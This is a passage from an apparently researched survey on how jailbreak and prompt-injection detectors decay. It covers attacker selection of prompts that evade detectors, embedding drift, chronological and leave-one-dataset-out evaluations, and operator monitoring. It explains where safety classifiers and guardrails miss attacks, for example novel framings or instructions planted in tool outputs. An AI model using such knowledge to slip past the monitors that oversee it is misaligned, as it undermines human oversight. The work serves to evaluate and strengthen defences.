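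Some new jailbreak styles are more like known ones than others. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a monitor to detect when attacks come from an unknown method. They prove that a short run of prompts is enough to recognise a method that differs clearly from every known one, but their guarantee weakens as the new method gets closer to a known one. A frozen detector probably works best on these similar methods, such as the mutated templates that Prompt Guard caught. A detector can therefore do well on a held-out attack and still miss a style that has little in common with its training data.

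### Attackers keep what gets through

Attackers also choose their styles partly by testing them on the detector. Wang, Ji and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the detector allows it and the model then produces harmful content. A jailbreak that fails either test gives its author little reason to reuse or share it. Let w_k and m_k again be style k's share of attacks and the detector's miss rate on it. If attackers copy whatever gets past the detector, the share of style k in the next round is

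w′_k = w_k·m_k / Σ w_j·m_j

where the sum runs over all styles. Take the earlier example of a detector that misses 0.2% of old styles and half of a new one, and let the new style start at 1% of attacks. The detector misses about 0.7% of attacks overall, but 72% of the attacks it misses use the new style. If everyone copies those, the new style makes up 72% of the next round and the overall miss rate jumps to 36%. The detector hasn't changed, and neither has its miss rate on any one style.

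Real attackers adapt more slowly than this, because a jailbreak has to work on the model as well as get past the detector, and many attackers never see what others have found. Some attackers in the Talos logs kept using simple claims of permission. But attackers still tend to move toward prompts the detector misses, so a shift they cause is likely to reduce detection more than a random change in wording of the same size.

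Automated attacks can go through this process within one conversation. The adaptive multi-turn attack in the survey uses several language-model agents that plan and revise the attack as they go. It succeeded 91% of the time against Llama 3 8B alone, and 64% to 97% with a guardrail. But attackers can select only from the variations they try. The genetic search described above tested hundreds of candidates per request and still rarely got past the guard, probably because its variations didn't include the kind of wording the guard missed.

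### When the model underneath changes

A detector's inputs can also become unfamiliar even if the prompts stay the same. A probe's weights fit only one model's activations, and some other detectors depend in the same way on embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. If an update to the model changes a linear detector's input from x to x + e, the score changes by w·e, where w is the detector's weight vector. A large enough change can push jailbreaks below the threshold and benign prompts above it.

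Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated distribution shift with a classifier of toxic comments. They trained it on embeddings from two small Qwen models, froze it, and added increasing amounts of random noise to the test embeddings. They measured how often the classifier scored a random toxic comment above a random harmless one; guessing would give 50%. The rate started at 85% to 90%, fell by less than 5% while the noise level σ stayed below 0.01, and was about 50% at σ = 0.028.

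The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73% as its accuracy collapsed, so an operator who watched only average confidence could easily have missed the failure. Of the classifier's errors, 72% had a confidence above 80%. Random noise can change the sign of a linear score without bringing it closer to zero, and a score far from zero counts as confident even if its sign is wrong.

At a noise level of 0.02, the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues shifts an embedding by about 60% of its length and turns it by around 30 degrees. They describe this as a shift of 2%, or about one degree, which would make the classifier extremely fragile. But their formula applies the noise separately to each of roughly 900 coordinates, so the total shift is about 0.02·√900 = 0.6. The experiment shows that a large change in embeddings can ruin a frozen classifier without lowering its confidence much.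 The researchers didn't compare two real versions of a model, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, so it is still unclear how much damage a routine update does.

A classifier that reads only the prompt's text doesn't have this problem. A response classifier may have a milder form of it, because a new model can phrase its answers differently. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining embedding-based classifiers every time the model changes. A model update is easier to plan for than a new jailbreak style, since the operator usually knows its date in advance.

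## Measuring the decay on dated prompts

To measure how quickly a detector loses accuracy, researchers need dated prompts so they can train it on earlier ones and test it on later ones. This is called a chronological split. Malware researchers worked out the rules for such tests several years before anyone applied them to jailbreaks, and they have far more data. The main evidence for jailbreak detectors is still one dataset from 2023, on which a frozen detector lost about five percentage points in nine months.

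### Rules for a chronological test

By 2018, researchers had reported scores of up to 0.99 out of 1 for Android malware classifiers. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that unrealistic tests had inflated such scores and proposed three rules for better tests.

The most basic rule is that every training example must be older than every test example. Many malware researchers had instead used cross-validation, which means shuffling the data, dividing them into ten parts, and testing on each part after training on the other nine. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so a shuffled training set usually contains programs from the same families as those in the test set. A classifier in real use has no such examples to learn from when a new family first appears. Jailbreaks that users copy and adapt from one template create the same problem.

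Malicious and harmless examples must also come from the same period. In Android malware detection, if the malware is older than the harmless apps, a classifier can tell them apart by age, for example by whether they use functions that Android added later. Similarly, a detector trained on jailbreaks from 2023 and benign prompts from 2026 could learn to treat prompts that name newer models as benign.

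Finally, the test data need a realistic share of malware. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8% of apps, and Pendlebury and colleagues settled on 10%. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall (another name for the true positive rate):

F1 = 2·precision·recall / (precision + recall)

An unrealistic share of malicious examples can completely hide the decay. On apps newer than its training data, the Drebin malware classifier scored 0.58 when malware made up 10% of both the training and test apps, and 0.94 when it made up 90% of both. The MaMaDroid classifier's score rose from 0.32 to 0.96. A classifier trained mostly on malware tends to flag too many apps, but this barely lowers its score when the test contains few harmless ones.

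Pendlebury and colleagues also recommend a separate score for each month, because a running total mixes recent failures with earlier successes. To compare classifiers by a single number, they calculate the area under time. Where f(x_k) is the score in the kth of N test periods,

AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})]/2

and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Suppose that a detector catches 99%, 98%, 95%, 88% and 75% of jailbreaks in five successive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 98.5%, 96.5%, 91.5% and 81.5%, and the mean of those four is 92%. A detector that caught a steady 92% every month would have the same area under time, although by the fifth month it would be missing 8% of jailbreaks and the other one 25%. The measure is therefore most useful alongside the monthly scores.

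### How much malware detectors lose

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the earlier paper, doubles the Android dataset to 259,230 apps and lengthens the test from two years to four. Besides Drebin, it tests DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The table compares F1 scores from cross-validation with the area under time for classifiers trained on 2014 apps and never updated.

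| Classifier | Study | Test period | Cross-validation | Area under time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Pendlebury and colleagues | 24 months | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | Pendlebury and colleagues | 24 months | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | Kan and colleagues | 48 months | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | Kan and colleagues | 48 months | 0.84 | 0.49 |

Most of the loss came from missed malware. Over the four years, Drebin's precision averaged 0.75 and its recall 0.39, so in an average month it missed about 61% of malicious apps. Age explains only part of the shortfall, since Drebin scored only 0.79 even when Kan and colleagues retrained it every month on all the new apps with correct labels.

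The decline was also uneven. Drebin's average score was 0.75 in the first three months of testing and 0.31 at the start of the third year. It recovered to 0.55 near the end of the fourth year, then fell to 0.14 in the last three months. DeepDrebin looked more durable than Drebin over two years but not over four. A short test, or one that relies heavily on its final months, can therefore misrepresent how a classifier ages.

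Results from other datasets vary widely. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of apps and saw its F1 score fall from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. A single frozen classifier missed an average of 38% of malware over seven years. But Kan and colleagues found much less decay outside Android. A classifier for Windows programs had an area under time of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files had 0.97 over ten weeks. They suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, though ten weeks may also be too short to reveal much drift. Malware research therefore provides no standard rate of decay to apply to jailbreaks.

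### How Piet and colleagues built JailbreaksOverTime

Jailbreak researchers have no large public archive of dated prompts like those that exist for apps. Piet and colleagues note that privacy restrictions prevent them from testing on model providers' traffic, and that most jailbreak datasets lack dates. Their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, combines several sources and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023.

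Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted universal jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked. The site has closed, but Piet and colleagues collected 188 Internet Archive snapshots of it, dated 26 February to 27 December 2023. They excluded multi-turn jailbreaks and those with no marked place for a payload, which left 76 exploits.

The snapshots record votes, not how often people used each exploit, so Piet and colleagues simulated the usage. Let v_i be the upvotes minus the downvotes of exploit i on a given day, which they estimated by drawing straight lines between snapshots. They assume two types of user. Novices choose well-known exploits, with weights

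φ_i = v_i if v_i > 0, and 0 otherwise

while experienced users follow whatever is gaining votes, with weights

φ_i = dv_i/dt if dv_i/dt > 0, and 0 otherwise

For each simulated jailbreak, the user is equally likely to be a novice or experienced, and picks exploit i with probability φ_i / Σφ_j. For example, suppose the site lists only two exploits. The older has 900 votes and gains one a day, and the newer has 100 votes and gains nine a day. A novice picks the older one 90% of the time and an experienced user picks it 10% of the time, so each exploit makes up half of the simulated attacks. The full simulation drew ten jailbreaks a day over ten months, for a total of 3,000.

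Piet and colleagues treat the day an exploit received the most net votes as the day it became known, and they add it to the simulation only then. This delay could make the drift look larger than it was, because a defender who watched the site could have collected the exploit when someone first posted it, perhaps weeks earlier.

The other 900 or so jailbreaks are the relabelled posts from the collection by Shen and colleagues. Most jailbreaks from each source lacked a payload, so the researchers added a different harmful request to each of those. They drew these requests from public datasets without regard to date, so only the exploits change over the ten months, not the payloads.

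The benign prompts come from WildChat and cover the same months as the jailbreaks, as the rule about matching periods requires. A detector might still learn to recognise the website a prompt came from. It might also learn to associate harmful requests with jailbreaks, which would help it catch a new exploit with a familiar kind of payload. It couldn't rely on this alone, because about 1,150 WildChat prompts drew a toxic response from the test model without being jailbreaks, and the dataset apparently keeps them as benign.

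Jailbreaks make up about 17% of the dataset, far more than in ordinary traffic. This would distort an F1 score, as it did for malware, but it doesn't affect the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate.

### Results for the frozen detector

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on the first month of data and tested it on the following nine months without updating it. They also tested other frozen detectors. The table gives each detector's true positive rate at three false positive rates, with a dash where they reported no figure.

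| Frozen detector | At 1% | At 0.3% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the first month | 98.0% | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| The same detector, last month of data only | 97.5% | – | 94.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the first week | 98.0% | 95.5% | – |
| Small classifier on top of an unmodified Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | – | – |
| TinyLlama, trained on the first month | 93.5% | – | – |
| Prompt Guard | 86.9% | – | – |

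At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the main detector's false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in the last month. The increase was largest at strict thresholds. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector missed only 2.5% of that month's jailbreaks, which suggests that many of those it missed at 0.1% scored only slightly below the threshold.

TinyLlama, about a third of the size, scored lower, at 93.5%. It reached 99.7% when Piet and colleagues retrained it weekly with correct labels, so its lower score is probably due more to outdated training than to size.

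Prompt Guard's 86.9% doesn't measure decay, because Piet and colleagues didn't train the classifier on their data and Meta released it in 2024, after the newest jailbreak in the dataset. Prompt Guard accepts only 512 tokens at once, so they split longer prompts and used the highest score from any piece. A long benign prompt therefore had several chances to score highly, which may have forced a higher threshold and lowered the true positive rate.

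The main detector's whole-period results have an uncertainty of plus or minus 2 percentage points. At a false positive rate of 1%, its result is 98.0%, so the range reaches 100% and the loss is hard to distinguish from chance. At 0.1%, the range is 93.8% to 97.8%, clearly below the 99.7% that the same detector reaches with weekly retraining. The evidence for decay is therefore strongest at 0.1%, the false positive rate that operators care about most.

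Piet and colleagues calculated this uncertainty from ten runs with different random seeds. The retrained detectors varied by less than 0.1 points. Two frozen detectors trained on the same month of data can apparently perform quite differently on later prompts, perhaps because they learn different features that work equally well at first. The uncertainty doesn't cover the last-month results, which come from a single run.

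Those results also depend on few prompts. The last month probably contains about 400 jailbreaks, so a miss rate of 5.5% means about 20 missed prompts. It also contains about 2,000 benign prompts, and if Piet and colleagues set the threshold on these alone, a false positive rate of 0.1% allows only two false alarms. One or two unusual benign prompts could have noticeably changed the result.

How the loss developed over the nine months is also unclear. Piet and colleagues do not publish monthly detection rates or say which month the starting figure of 99.8% comes from. If the true positive rate had fallen in a straight line from 99.8% to 94.5%, it would have averaged about 97.2%. The reported rate for the whole period is lower, at 95.8%, so most of the loss may have come early, or some middle months may have been worse than the last. A steady decline is still possible, given the uncertainty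 of 2 points. Piet and colleagues do plot each day's lowest score for a jailbreak and highest score for a benign prompt, averaged over 28 days, and conclude from these that the drift was fairly slow.

The result can be roughly converted to an F1 score for comparison with the malware studies. If 10% of prompts were jailbreaks and the false positive rate stayed at 0.1%, a drop in the true positive rate from 99.8% to 94.5% would lower the F1 score from 0.9945 to 0.9672. By this estimate, the frozen jailbreak detector's score fell by about 0.027 in nine months, while the score of the Android classifier that Chen and colleagues tested fell by 0.23 in six. Jailbreaks may have changed more slowly than Android malware in 2023, but the way Piet and colleagues built and tested their detector probably accounts for some of the difference.

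### What the five-point loss supports

The result is good evidence that a detector can become less accurate within a few months as the popularity of ordinary forum jailbreaks changes, even when no one is trying to evade it. It is much weaker evidence of how fast a deployed detector decays.

One reason is that the 3,000 simulated jailbreaks have little variety for their number. The simulation drew them from a pool of 76 exploits, two of which it never picked, and an exploit that stayed popular appears in both the training and test data with different payloads. The nine test months contain roughly 3,500 jailbreaks, so a miss rate of 4.2% is about 150 misses. A single exploit that made up a little over 5% of the simulated attacks and always got past the detector could account for all of them. With a different set of popular exploits, the loss might have been close to zero or several times larger.

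The simulated attackers also don't respond to the detector. People on JailbreakChat voted on whether an exploit worked against a chatbot before the detector existed. People who face a deployed detector have a reason to find and copy prompts it misses, so its miss rate could rise faster than in the simulation.

Piet and colleagues studied only single-turn universal jailbreaks, and they acknowledge that multi-turn and single-purpose attacks may drift differently. Their dataset also has no machine-optimised text. When they tested their weekly retrained detector on two automated attacks that produce such text, it caught only 9% of the prompts from one and 12% from the other.

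The frozen detector may also have benefited from data newer than its training month. Meta released its base model, Llama-3.2-3B, in 2024, so the original training data could have included jailbreaks from late 2023 found on the web, and Meta may have used similar ones in safety training. Only the fine-tuning data follows the chronological split. The performance of a detector built entirely from what was available in March 2023 might have dropped more. Malware classifiers such as Drebin don't have this advantage because they learn only from the apps in their training set.

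A false positive rate is easier to hold fixed in a study than in practice. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on evaluating detectors that read a model's activations, explains that a threshold chosen on one set of benign prompts may produce a different false positive rate on other traffic. Piet and colleagues compare detectors at the same false positive rate, so their figures don't show whether a threshold set in March would have caused more false alarms by December.

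Most of these problems would make the measured decay too small. The delayed entry of new exploits would make it too large, and the small number of exploits could have biased the result in either direction. A detector that still catches 94.5% of jailbreaks after nine months doesn't demonstrate Piet and colleagues' claim that a fixed classifier will "eventually become ineffective", though the claim may well be true.

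### Evidence after 2023

As of December 2026, there appears to be no later dataset of dated prompts for jailbreak detectors, and no independent replication of the result. The evidence from dated prompts therefore ends before long-context and multi-turn attacks became a common research subject, and almost three years before the newest jailbreak styles.

Malware researchers have much more dated data than jailbreak researchers. *LAMDA* (2025) covers over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing, and *McNdroid* (2026) also spans 12 years. Jailbreak prompts are plentiful, but few are dated. JailbreakDB, released with *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025), contains 445,752 jailbreaks from 48 sources. It records each prompt's source and tactic, but not when it was written.

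When prompts have no dates, researchers usually leave some styles out of training and treat them as new. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) does this with five types of jailbreak, one at a time, and Qian and colleagues do it with ten sources of attack. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) covers prompt injection, a related attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. Its detector was 100% accurate on a random split of the data but about 75.5% accurate on a test set consisting mostly of three types withheld from training. Leong tested a drift monitor by inserting real jailbreaks into a stream of prompts at a chosen point, and states that this does not test a natural shift over time.

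These experiments estimate how often a detector misses a style it has never seen, but the overall miss rate also depends on how many attackers adopt the style and how soon. Piet and colleagues had to estimate both from votes on a single website, and that source ended in 2023.

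## Why static benchmark scores overstate later performance

Most published scores for jailbreak detectors come from static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled prompts, usually without dates. Researchers often pool several of these datasets, shuffle the prompts, train a detector on most of them and test it on the rest. With this random split, nearly every test prompt comes from a source that also supplied training prompts. The training data has no examples of a jailbreak style that appears later, so a high score on a random split is weak evidence that the detector will catch it.

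### How a random split helps the detector

Prompts from the same source tend to share templates and formatting. This probably contributed to the perfect score that *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* reports on a random split, where about 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. The overlap is probably greater than in most datasets, because a program assembled many of the prompts from 12 task templates and 48 short documents. But the detector scored much lower on unfamiliar types of attack, mainly because its training data lacked examples of them. Adding 24 such examples to about 4,200 training prompts raised its performance on part of the test set from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither a larger training set nor a larger model made a comparable difference.

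Some datasets also repeat the same underlying request. *Beyond AUROC* found that the prompts in one published set of machine-optimised attacks all made one request and differed mainly in the suffix. A detector trained and tested on a random split of that set could have scored well by memorising the request. The paper rebuilt the set with 850 different requests.

The source of a prompt can also reveal its label, because many datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts. If all the emails in a pool come from a benign collection, a detector can learn that emails are safe. It will then classify every email in a random test set correctly but miss later attacks that arrive in emails. Very simple methods can exploit such patterns. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a classifier that only counted single words was competitive with much larger detectors on test data from familiar sources.

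Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, split nine public sources of prompts in two ways. On a random split, a classifier based mainly on word frequencies caught 95.9% of malicious prompts, and a fine-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters caught 97.1%. When the researchers trained on four sources and tested on the other five, the first caught 26.0% and the second 66.5%. The training sources contain mostly jailbreaks and the test sources mostly plain harmful requests, so some of the drop comes from a change in the task.

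The F1 scores in this study are easy to misread because 97% of the prompts from the held-out sources are malicious, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.985. Gemma scored 0.795 after training on the other four sources and 0.997 after training on the random mixture, which included prompts from all five test sources and probably many of the test prompts themselves.

### The leave-one-dataset-out study

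Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect of random splits on a much wider collection of 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a hidden password, and the benign prompts include ordinary emails and instructions. Only two of the datasets, with about 3,200 prompts in total, consist mainly of jailbreaks, although several mixed datasets contain some. The study is therefore about detectors of malicious prompts in general.

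The detectors are linear probes on four language models. For each model, Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the datasets together, with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. If the datasets are D_1 to D_K, the procedure trains a probe f on all of them except D_i, tests it on D_i, and repeats this for every i:

LODO_i = Metric(f_{D∖D_i}, D_i)

Here D∖D_i means all the datasets except D_i, and the metric can be accuracy or any other score. Fomin merged two datasets that used the same system prompt, which left 17 rounds. Each prompt gets its score from a probe trained without any data from that prompt's dataset.

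The main metric is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold and isn't distorted when a test set contains different numbers of attacks and benign inputs.

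For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation but 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. The share of pairs of malicious and benign prompts that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUC fell by 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. The datasets' official test sets also overstated performance, giving Llama an AUC of 0.997, because their prompts came from the same sources as the training data.

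Combining scores from 17 separately trained probes may exaggerate the gap, since a score of 0.6 needn't mean the same thing for each probe. But ranking was also poor within some datasets. On BIPIA, a collection of instructions planted in emails, tables and code, the AUC was only 0.655.

The drop in accuracy varied greatly between datasets. Accuracy on Mosscap, a set of password-extraction attempts, was 99.5% when the probe was trained on other Mosscap prompts and 79.4% when it wasn't. On the mixed dataset jayavibhav, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, but on another, SafeGuard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench, a similar collection. Results also differed between models. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which plants instructions in the output of software tools, while the Qwen-3.5-2B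 probe caught none.

Datasets with only one label can't fully explain the accuracy gap. On five datasets with a more even mix of attacks and benign prompts, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation than under cross-validation.

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with two of Meta's guardrails, Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaGuard. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught, with the probe's threshold set to match each guardrail's false positive rate.

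| Kind of attack | Prompt Guard 2, at 0.4% | Probe, at 0.4% | LlamaGuard, at 3.0% | Probe, at 3.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Instructions planted in other text | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 100% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

The probe did better than LlamaGuard on everything except plain harmful requests, which LlamaGuard was specifically trained to recognise. At the stricter false positive rate, the probe caught fewer than half as many jailbreaks as Prompt Guard 2. It also did worse on planted instructions, although Fomin claims in the summary that it leads there. The AUC of 0.912 does not show this weakness because it averages over all thresholds, and operators use only the strictest ones. The comparison may also favour the guardrails, because Meta could have trained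 them on some of these public datasets, while the probe was not trained on any data from the dataset used to test it.

### Dataset shortcuts

To find out what the detectors relied on, Fomin trained further probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. A feature is a dataset shortcut if its importance to the probe depends heavily on a particular dataset. Fomin measures this by the feature's coefficient retention,

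r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j

where w_j is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out.

Suppose there are three datasets, and a role-play feature and a password feature both have a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. When each dataset is left out in turn, the role-play feature's weights are 1.8, 1.9 and 2.1. Its retention is the lowest ratio to the full weight, 1.8/2.0, or 0.9. The password feature's weights are 2.0, 0.2 and 1.9, so its retention is 0.1. The probe learned to treat passwords as a sign of attack almost entirely from the second dataset.

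Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 for Gemma (44%) were shortcuts. The share depends a lot on the cut-off; for Llama, it would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is misleading, because a similar feature may take over some of its weight when a dataset is left out.

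A separate classifier used the features to identify a prompt's source among 18 datasets with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A detector trained on the pooled data could therefore learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks.

But removing the 14 shortcut features only lowered the probe's average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out scores.

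Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. They included penalising a model for retaining information about the source, giving small datasets more weight, and balancing the classes. Their effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The worst result came from erasing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source, which raised accuracy on one collection of email attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Erasing 16 random directions made almost no difference.

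Fomin takes this as evidence that the signals for source and harmfulness partly overlap. Some overlap seems unavoidable, since the same wording can identify both an attack and its source. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, reweighting the others can't make up for leaving it out. Part of the gap is therefore probably due to a lack of relevant examples rather than a flaw that better training could correct. The large improvement from 24 added examples in the prompt-injection study fits this explanation.

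In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) have since made some progress on this gap, though they don't claim to have eliminated it. They added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction. Under leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the average AUC rose by 3.8 points for a Llama model and 3.2 for a Gemma model, but only 0.6 for a Qwen model that already did well. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

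### Tests on newly written prompts

A dataset left out of a detector's training may still not be new to the detector, because its base model may have been trained on it. *Gate AI* (2026), a benchmark comparison of security products, calls this almost certain for popular prompt-injection datasets.

Such leakage can raise scores substantially. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) deliberately added part of the test set to the training data of models that detect vulnerabilities in code. Adding 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. The paper also checked whether existing models had already been trained on one of the datasets and found no evidence that they had. The possibility of leakage is therefore a reason to doubt a benchmark score, but it doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

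Testing a detector on newly written prompts gives a less inflated score than testing it on a static benchmark. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

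Accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison because about 500 of the public prompts were benign, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guardrail that let nearly everything through would score much higher on the public set even if it recognised new attacks as well as old ones. The last two columns of the table correct for this by using the study's overall totals to estimate the share of harmful prompts caught. The ranges cover every possible result on the ten new benign prompts.

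| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

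The three guardrails with the best public scores caught far fewer of the new attacks. But LlamaGuard's apparent 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in the public set and a similar share of the new ones.

The new prompts may also have been harder for reasons other than being new. Young acknowledges a possible bias toward styles that seemed likely to succeed. Some prompts are ambiguous. One published example asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many operators would want their detector to allow that. The results are good evidence that a detector can score high on a benchmark and still have serious weaknesses, but not that it loses 57 points whenever attackers write something new.

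Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found an even larger difference among detectors that screen AI agents' inputs for prompt injection. Liu generated benign outputs by replaying the correct tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and τ-bench, two benchmarks that simulate agents at work. Liu then generated malicious outputs the same way, with published attacks planted in the data. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Across fifteen detectors, the rankings on these two benchmarks were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

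PIGuard's training data included 1,116 prompts from BIPIA. None contained the exact attacks in Liu's test, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document. The training data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on them gave no advantage. Familiar formatting seems to have mattered more than familiar attack text.

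AgentDojo appeared in 2024, before PIGuard, so these attacks also predate the detector. A detector can therefore fail on an older attack if the surrounding text is unfamiliar, and some of the apparent decline in its performance after deployment may come from a mismatch that was there from the start.

New prompts also become less useful for testing over time. Ming and colleagues point out that public benchmarks generally don't expand as new jailbreaks appear, and they have released nine test sets for the six threats that Sangfor's detector had to learn. Once such sets are public, other developers can train on them, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

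### What each test measures

The main types of evaluation answer different questions.

| Evaluation | Test prompts | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Same sources and period as the training prompts | Performance if inputs stay much the same |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | A source missing from the training data, of any date | Performance on an unfamiliar source |
| Chronological split | Newer than every training prompt | Loss over a particular period |

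Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation ignores the order in which attacks appeared. It can train a detector on data from 2025 and test it on requests from 2023 as if they were new, which would not happen in deployment. The test data also differs from the training data in source, formatting and often kind of attack, all at once. A chronological split can include familiar styles that remain popular, as real traffic does, but it requires sources with reliable dates.

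This difference helps explain why leave-one-dataset-out losses can be much larger than the five points that Piet and colleagues measured over nine months. Their test jailbreaks came from the same websites as the training ones, and many used exploits that were already in the detector's training data. The detectors also differed, since one was a fine-tuned language model and the other was a linear probe. The chronological result is probably closer to the gradual loss an operator would see as forum jailbreaks change. The leave-one-dataset-out result is probably closer to the loss when an unfamiliar kind of input suddenly becomes common, but neither result shows how likely that is.

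None of these evaluations includes attackers who adapt to the detector. Fomin warns that a detector with a small leave-one-dataset-out gap may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it, and Liu treats detection rates on published attacks as upper limits.

The tests don't reproduce the proportions of real traffic either. Nearly half of Fomin's prompts are malicious. If only one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, as in the earlier example, the probe with a 3.0% false positive rate would raise about 54 false alarms for each jailbreak it caught. That estimate also depends on what benign users write. At its default threshold, the probe flagged 0.4% of the benign instructions in one dataset and 17.4% of the emails in another.

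## What operators of deployed classifiers measure and publish

A company that runs a detector can study its own traffic, which has the real mix of topics, lengths and attacks that benchmarks lack, but this traffic is unlabelled. Operators can still look for errors in several ways, though most of these methods are much better at finding false alarms than missed jailbreaks.

### What an operator can observe

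The easiest number to collect is the flag rate, the share of traffic that the detector flags. Where π is again the share of jailbreaks in the traffic,

flag rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

A higher flag rate can mean more false alarms or more attacks, and the operator can't tell which without reading some of the flagged prompts. Missed jailbreaks hardly affect the flag rate. In the earlier example, the number missed rose from 2 to 55 a day while the flag rate fell by less than 3%. The table compares the flag rate with the other main sources of evidence.

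| Measurement | Errors it can reveal | Errors it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Large increases in false alarms | Missed jailbreaks |
| Complaints and appeals | False alarms that users care about | Missed jailbreaks, and false alarms that users put up with |
| Labelled random sample of traffic | Both kinds, in their true proportions | Misses too rare to appear in the sample |
| New detector run silently beside the old one | Errors on prompts where the two disagree | Jailbreaks that both miss |
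| Red-team effort per successful break | Misses that skilled testers can find | False alarms, and how often real attackers succeed |
| Bug-bounty reports | Particular jailbreaks that work | False alarms, and jailbreaks whose finders keep them private |

Complaints come mostly from people the detector wrongly blocked, because attackers have no reason to report a success. Even false alarms can go unreported. For example, when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model. A user who gets a good enough answer from that model may not complain.

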